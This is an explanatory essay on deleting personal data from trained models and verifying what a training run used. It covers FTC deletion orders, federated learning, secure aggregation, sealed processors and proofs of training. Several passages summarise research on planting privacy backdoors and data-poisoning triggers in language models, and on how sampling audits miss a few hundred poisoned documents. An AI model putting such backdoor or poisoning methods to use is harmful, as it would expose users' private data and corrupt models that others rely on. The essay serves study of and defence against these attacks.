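US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete entire models because of how they obtained the data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, to delete algorithms that came even partly from data it had taken illegally from Facebook users. Mintz (2024) also describes the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which gave the photo storage company 90 days to destroy any models it had developed with improperly obtained user data. CyberScoop counted five such cases by the time the FTC acted against Amazon's camera company Ring.

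Orders to destroy a model avoid the technical problem of finding a record's influence within it. They also take away what the company gained by breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, acknowledges that the remedy helps deter violations and stop continuing harm, but argues that it has a serious flaw. One difficulty is proportionality, since an order covering anything built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data could destroy a model trained on trillions of words because of one small dataset. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, ordering targeted unlearning in some cases and destruction of the model in others.

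The FTC may now be less willing to use this power. On March 30, 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. According to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*, the settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything. The same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of the "more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*.

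Clarifai deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos and the models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026), although the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. By then the company had held the photos for about 12 years.

### Is it enough to delete the source data?

Most deletion requests aren't backed by such an order. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that companies instead delete the person's source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from future training, but don't retrain existing models. Kota defends this practice when the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model isn't memorizing or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota thinks the company should reconsider retraining at its next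 planned update. No regulator has yet tested this position in an enforcement case.

There is a good argument for deleting Dana's message and excluding it from later training, without changing the current model. A company can use its records to prove that it did both, but it can't reliably prove that approximate unlearning worked. If a large model saw the message only once, retraining would also do little for Dana, because the model retains little from a single pass. Retraining for her alone would be expensive and might expose someone else's data. And if the company replaces its models regularly, excluding her message eventually has the same effect as retraining.

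That last point holds only if the new model starts afresh. If the company continues training the old weights, or trains the new model on text that the old one wrote, traces of Dana's message can carry over even though the message is gone. Excluding her from future web crawls is also difficult, because the company has to keep enough information about her to recognize her data when they reappear.

A more basic objection, from those who see erasure as a right, is that Article 17 doesn't require Dana to show that a model is likely to leak her message. If companies never have to change a trained model, they can keep benefiting from data that people have asked them to delete.

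The objection that retraining is too expensive is also much weaker for fine-tuned models. A support company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few thousand chats can go back to the original weights and repeat the fine-tuning without Dana's message. This costs far less than training a base model and removes her message from the fine-tuning stage exactly. Fine-tuned models are also more likely than base models to have memorized her message, so she benefits more from having them retrained.

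For a large base model, Kota's position depends mainly on the memorization tests. A low average leakage rate is only weak evidence that the model won't leak Dana's message, so the company needs to test for that message specifically, with many attempts. It has to do this before erasing the source record, because afterwards it won't have the text to compare with the model's answers.

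## Training without pooling data, and proving what a training run did

A company that retrains its support model without Dana's message usually still depends on training code and a base model that other people made. Either can leak the company's data, however careful the company is.

### Leaks in bought-in code and models

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a dishonest supplier of training code. The customer runs the code on private data in an isolated environment, so the supplier does not see the data during training. The customer checks that the model is accurate and releases it, and the supplier then recovers the data from the model. One text classifier leaked 70 percent of the 10,000 documents it had trained on, with no loss of accuracy. Another model only classified faces by gender, so each query revealed one bit, but the researchers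 still recovered 17 complete photographs from its training set. Large networks have spare capacity, so a customer can learn little from a normal accuracy score about what else a network has stored.

A dishonest supplier can also tamper with a pretrained model. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of image and text models so that later fine-tuning would capture individual examples. With access to the fine-tuned weights, they reconstructed dozens of these examples. Another 2024 paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors*, describes altering models to make membership inference easier.

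Feng and Tramèr also tested models fine-tuned with differential privacy. Some companies accept a weak guarantee, with an ε above 9, partly because audits usually find less leakage than the guarantee allows. With a tampered base model, the leakage came close to the maximum allowed. A weak guarantee is therefore risky for a company that doesn't trust the maker of its base model.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the case closest to Dana's. It shows that the maker of an open-weight language model can prepare the model so that the maker can later extract the data companies use to fine-tune it. The maker needs only ordinary access to the company's finished product. In realistic tests, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 user queries word for word, and 94.9 percent when they knew how the queries began. The altered models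 did about as well as normal ones on general tests.

The attack works because some popular training tools teach a model to predict the user's message as well as the reply. A support company that trains its model to predict only the replies would probably prevent much of the leak, though a reply can also repeat a customer's details. These are laboratory demonstrations and don't show that anyone has released such a model.

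Outsiders can also interfere with training by putting harmful documents where a developer will collect them, which is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

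This result matters for verifying a training run because a check that misses a few hundred documents can miss a successful attack. However, the gibberish that the attack produced is a nuisance rather than a privacy breach, and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights.

### Federated learning, round by round

Suppose 20 online shops want to train one support model together, but none of them wants to hand over its customers' messages. In federated learning, the messages stay where they are and the shops share only changes to the model. A round works like this:

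1. A central server sends every shop the current weights, θ.
2. Each shop runs the model on its own messages and calculates an update, *G*, which is the gradient of the loss on those messages.
3. The shops send their updates to the server.
4. The server averages the updates from all *c* shops and takes a step of size η: θ ← θ − η · (*G*₁ + … + *G*_c) / *c*.
5. The server sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

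In many versions, each shop takes several training steps before it reports back, which saves communication.

Training without pooling data avoids creating a central database that a thief could steal or a court could demand. But an update can still reveal the messages used to compute it. Many language models, for example, have a separate row of weights for each token they can read, and in some of these models, a row changes only if its token appears in the training text. If a shop's update came from Dana's message alone, the changed rows would show that the message contained "parcel", "refund" and the pieces of her surname, but not their order.

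Attacks can recover far more than lists of words. *SOMP* (2026) cites one that reconstructed whole batches of text exactly from updates. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) recovered private text even when participants trained only adapters, small sets of weights added to an otherwise fixed model. These attacks get harder as an update covers more text, but *TIGER* (2026) warns that failed attacks may make the risk look smaller than it is.

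### Hiding each update in a sum

The server needs only the total of the updates, so the shops can hide the individual ones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes how. Each pair of shops agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One shop adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

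Suppose three shops have updates of 5, 7 and 2, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any result:

| Shop | Real update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 31 (shared with B) + 48 (shared with C) | 84 |
| B | 7 | − 31 (shared with A) + 90 (shared with C) | 66 |
| C | 2 | − 48 (shared with A) − 90 (shared with B) | 64 |
| Total | 14 | 0 | 214, which becomes 14 |

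The server gets a total of 14. It can't infer anything about Shop A's original number from the 84, because a different mask could have turned any other number into 84. A real update contains millions of numbers, and each gets its own mask.

If shop C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel and the total is useless. Each shop therefore gives the others pieces of its secrets beforehand, so that the remaining shops can help the server remove C's masks. But if C was only slow and its masked update arrived later, the server would already know those masks and could read the update. To prevent this, every shop also adds a private random number to its update. The other shops will help the server remove either a shop's shared masks or its private number, but never both.

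*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the steps of secure aggregation: the participants publish keys, share secrets, send masked updates, check that they agree on who is still present, and remove the remaining masks. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a well-known version less than doubles the data sent. It still works if a third of the devices drop out, and it stays secure if an attacker controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server.

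However, the total can itself reveal data. With only two shops, each can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's exactly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even when several others take part. Using only the averaged update, one participant recovered up to 80.2 percent of the others' sentences exactly, and every sentence it reported was real. Secure aggregation wouldn't stop this attack, because participants can work out the average from the weights they receive in each round.

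The experiment favored the attacker in some ways, because participants trained all the weights, sent the gradient from a single step and added no noise. Google's keyboard training, which combines updates from thousands of phones in each round and adds noise, is probably a much harder target. A group of 20 shops or a few hospitals that adds no noise is more exposed.

### Sealed processors

The shops could instead pool their messages on a machine with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. Even the machine's administrator is supposed to see only encrypted data.

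The shops also need to know that they are sending their data to a real sealed processor running the right program. Remote attestation lets them check:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
2. It signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer put into the chip.
3. Each shop checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to.
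4. If both match, the shop sends its messages through an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

Since 2024, Microsoft's cloud service Azure has rented out machines that extend this protection from an AMD processor to an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. A company can fine-tune a model on such a machine without having to trust Microsoft's administrators with its data.

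A company that relies on sealed processors still has to trust the chip makers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they monitored the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge attestations, including ones that made work on an Nvidia chip look protected when it was not. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Few outsiders have that access, but a cloud provider's staff do, and sealed processors are meant to keep them out too. Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against physical attacks like this.

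Attestation also shows only which program ran, not whether the program is malicious. Song and colleagues assumed that their data-leaking code ran in an isolated environment. Somebody still has to read the code, and the shops have to trust that person's judgment.

### Re-running parts of a training run

A regulator might want evidence that a company trained on the data it declared. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, called this "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a procedure for it:

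1. The developer calculates a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights.
3. It gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier confirms that the starting weights and data order match the hash, then runs quick tests on every segment between two checkpoints.
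5. The verifier trains again on a few segments, especially suspicious ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The first step prevents a fraud in which a developer trains on forbidden data and then constructs an innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. Under this procedure, altering even one character of the data changes its order and the starting weights.

The quick tests rely on memorization. Choi and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss is on a training example than on examples it has never seen. On average, this gap was largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. If the gap peaks at a different checkpoint or not at all, the developer probably didn't train as it said. Testing 1 percent of the data increased the computation needed for training by 1.3 percent, not counting any segments the verifier retrains. Differential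 privacy suppresses memorization, so these tests would probably work less well on a model trained with it.

The procedure is good at catching a developer that left out data it claimed to have used, but much worse at catching small secret additions, because the verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. In the experiments, adding 5 percent more data from a different source to a segment of about 490 million tokens moved the weights noticeably further than expected. But Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1 percent of one segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect hidden backdoors or copyright violations involving so little data.

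It can't help Dana much either, because a company that promises to leave out her message and uses it anyway adds only a few dozen tokens to the training data.

Exact re-runs could catch such a small addition, but two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer can hide changes within that tolerance.

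*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained using arithmetic that gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple computers and ordinary processors. Anyone can repeat a training step and compare the results bit by bit, and hardware differences can't explain a mismatch. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check individual steps. This would reveal even a single undeclared document, but only if someone checked the step that used it. Gensyn also had to publish all the training data, which a company can't do with customer support chats.

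A private auditor can check a run without publishing the data, and can save time by sampling steps. The developer first commits to its records by handing over their hashes, so that it can't change them later. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier then picks segments using a random number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, so the developer can't know which ones to do honestly. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

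1 − [(*N* − *k*)! (*N* − *s*)!] / [*N*! (*N* − *k* − *s*)!]

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a training run with 200 steps, of which the auditor checks 10. The auditor has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one false step if 10 are false, 23 percent if five are, and only 5 percent if one is. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180. Sampling therefore works against a company that cheats throughout training, but is unlikely to catch one that slips in Dana's message once.

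Xia and colleagues also tested their system by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planting three false or skipped steps. A random audit stopped after catching one of them. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Making the calculations repeatable added 13 to 50 percent to training time. The auditor needs matching hardware and software and has to see the customers' messages. The system doesn't address harmful data that the developer openly declared.

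### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor check a training run without seeing the data or weights. It proves that someone performed a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret numbers involved. A company would commit to its dataset and weights, then prove that training on that dataset produced those weights.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, a system that lets auditors later ask further questions about what the company committed to. In principle, the company could prove that Dana's exact message wasn't in its training set without revealing the data that was, but this proof wouldn't rule out a reworded copy.

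The obstacle is cost. Training repeats an enormous calculation many times, and each step depends on the one before. The table compares the main published results:

| Source | Model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | Small network, 10 million weights | One update from 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, cited in Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT* | Image classifier, 10 million weights | One update | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
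| Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA* | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | One update to an adapter, from one example | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | One evaluation of the finished model | 41 to 131 seconds, plus a one-time commitment |

The first two times differ so much partly because Kaizen also aims to combine the proofs of many updates into one short proof, which takes extra work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) calculates that having an auditor repeat a training step is about 220 times as efficient as proving it with Kaizen.

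Suppose a shop fine-tunes an adapter on 5,000 messages, one at a time, in three passes, for a total of 15,000 updates. At Liao and colleagues' speeds, including fresh commitments for each update, the proofs would take about 48 days on one chip for the smallest model and 139 days for the slowest. The shop could divide the work among many chips, so this is expensive but possible. Proving the pretraining of a large model on trillions of words this way is not feasible.

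Liang and colleagues' times look better because their system proves how a finished model scores on chosen texts, not how it was trained. An auditor chooses the texts after the company has committed to the weights. They also added up the times from tests of separate components instead of timing a complete proof. The system could certify the model's loss on Dana's message without revealing the weights, but a low loss is poor evidence that the model trained on her message.

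### What the trainer can no longer check

These methods protect data by hiding it from the people who train the model, so those people can't check it. If the 20 shops use secure aggregation, the server's operator can't read Dana's message, but also can't detect that one shop mislabeled half its complaints or is deliberately poisoning the model. Souly and colleagues' result makes poisoning more worrying, because a single participant could easily contribute 250 poisoned documents.

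Other safeguards become harder too. The server can't filter out card numbers it never sees, so every shop has to run its own filter, and Dana's privacy depends on how well her shop's filter works. The server also can't undo her contribution later by subtracting the updates that included it, because it has only totals.

A sealed processor creates a similar problem if nobody may look inside. The shops can agree on a program that filters the data and rejects suspicious examples before training, and attestation will confirm that it ran. But they have to think of the checks beforehand, and no engineer can look through the examples when something goes wrong. If an auditor re-runs the training instead, the auditor can inspect everything, but one more organization then has access to Dana's message.

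The choice therefore depends on whom the shops distrust. If they mainly fear the cloud provider, a sealed processor is probably the most practical option, provided they trust the chip maker and accept the risk of physical attacks. If they fear one another, hiding the data may increase the risk. A regulator that suspects the developer needs access to the records, or a proof of what the training run did, which few companies could afford today.

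### What remains in the finished model

None of these methods makes a network memorize less. Secure aggregation gives the server the same total it would have calculated from unmasked updates, and a sealed processor runs the same training program as any other. The finished model can therefore repeat Dana's message about as easily as if the shops had pooled their records.

| Method | What it achieves when it works | What the finished model may still contain |
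|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The server sees only the total of the updates | Memorized messages from any shop, and hidden behavior planted by any shop |
| Trusted execution environment | The operator can't read the data, and the shops know which program ran | Memorized messages, and data that a dishonest program or base model was designed to store |
| Re-running selected segments | The declared data and code produced the segments checked | Memorized messages, a few undeclared documents, and harmful documents that the developer declared |
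| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data and code produced the weights | Memorized messages, and harmful documents in the committed data |

The shops would have to combine one of these methods with differential privacy to protect Dana from the finished model as well. They could also prove that they added the noise. Liang and colleagues cite a system that does this with a zero-knowledge proof, but it took 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 weights. Running published, differentially private training code in a sealed processor would take far less computing time. Dana would then have to trust the chip maker and whoever checked the code, and ε would have to be low enough to cover all the messages she has written.
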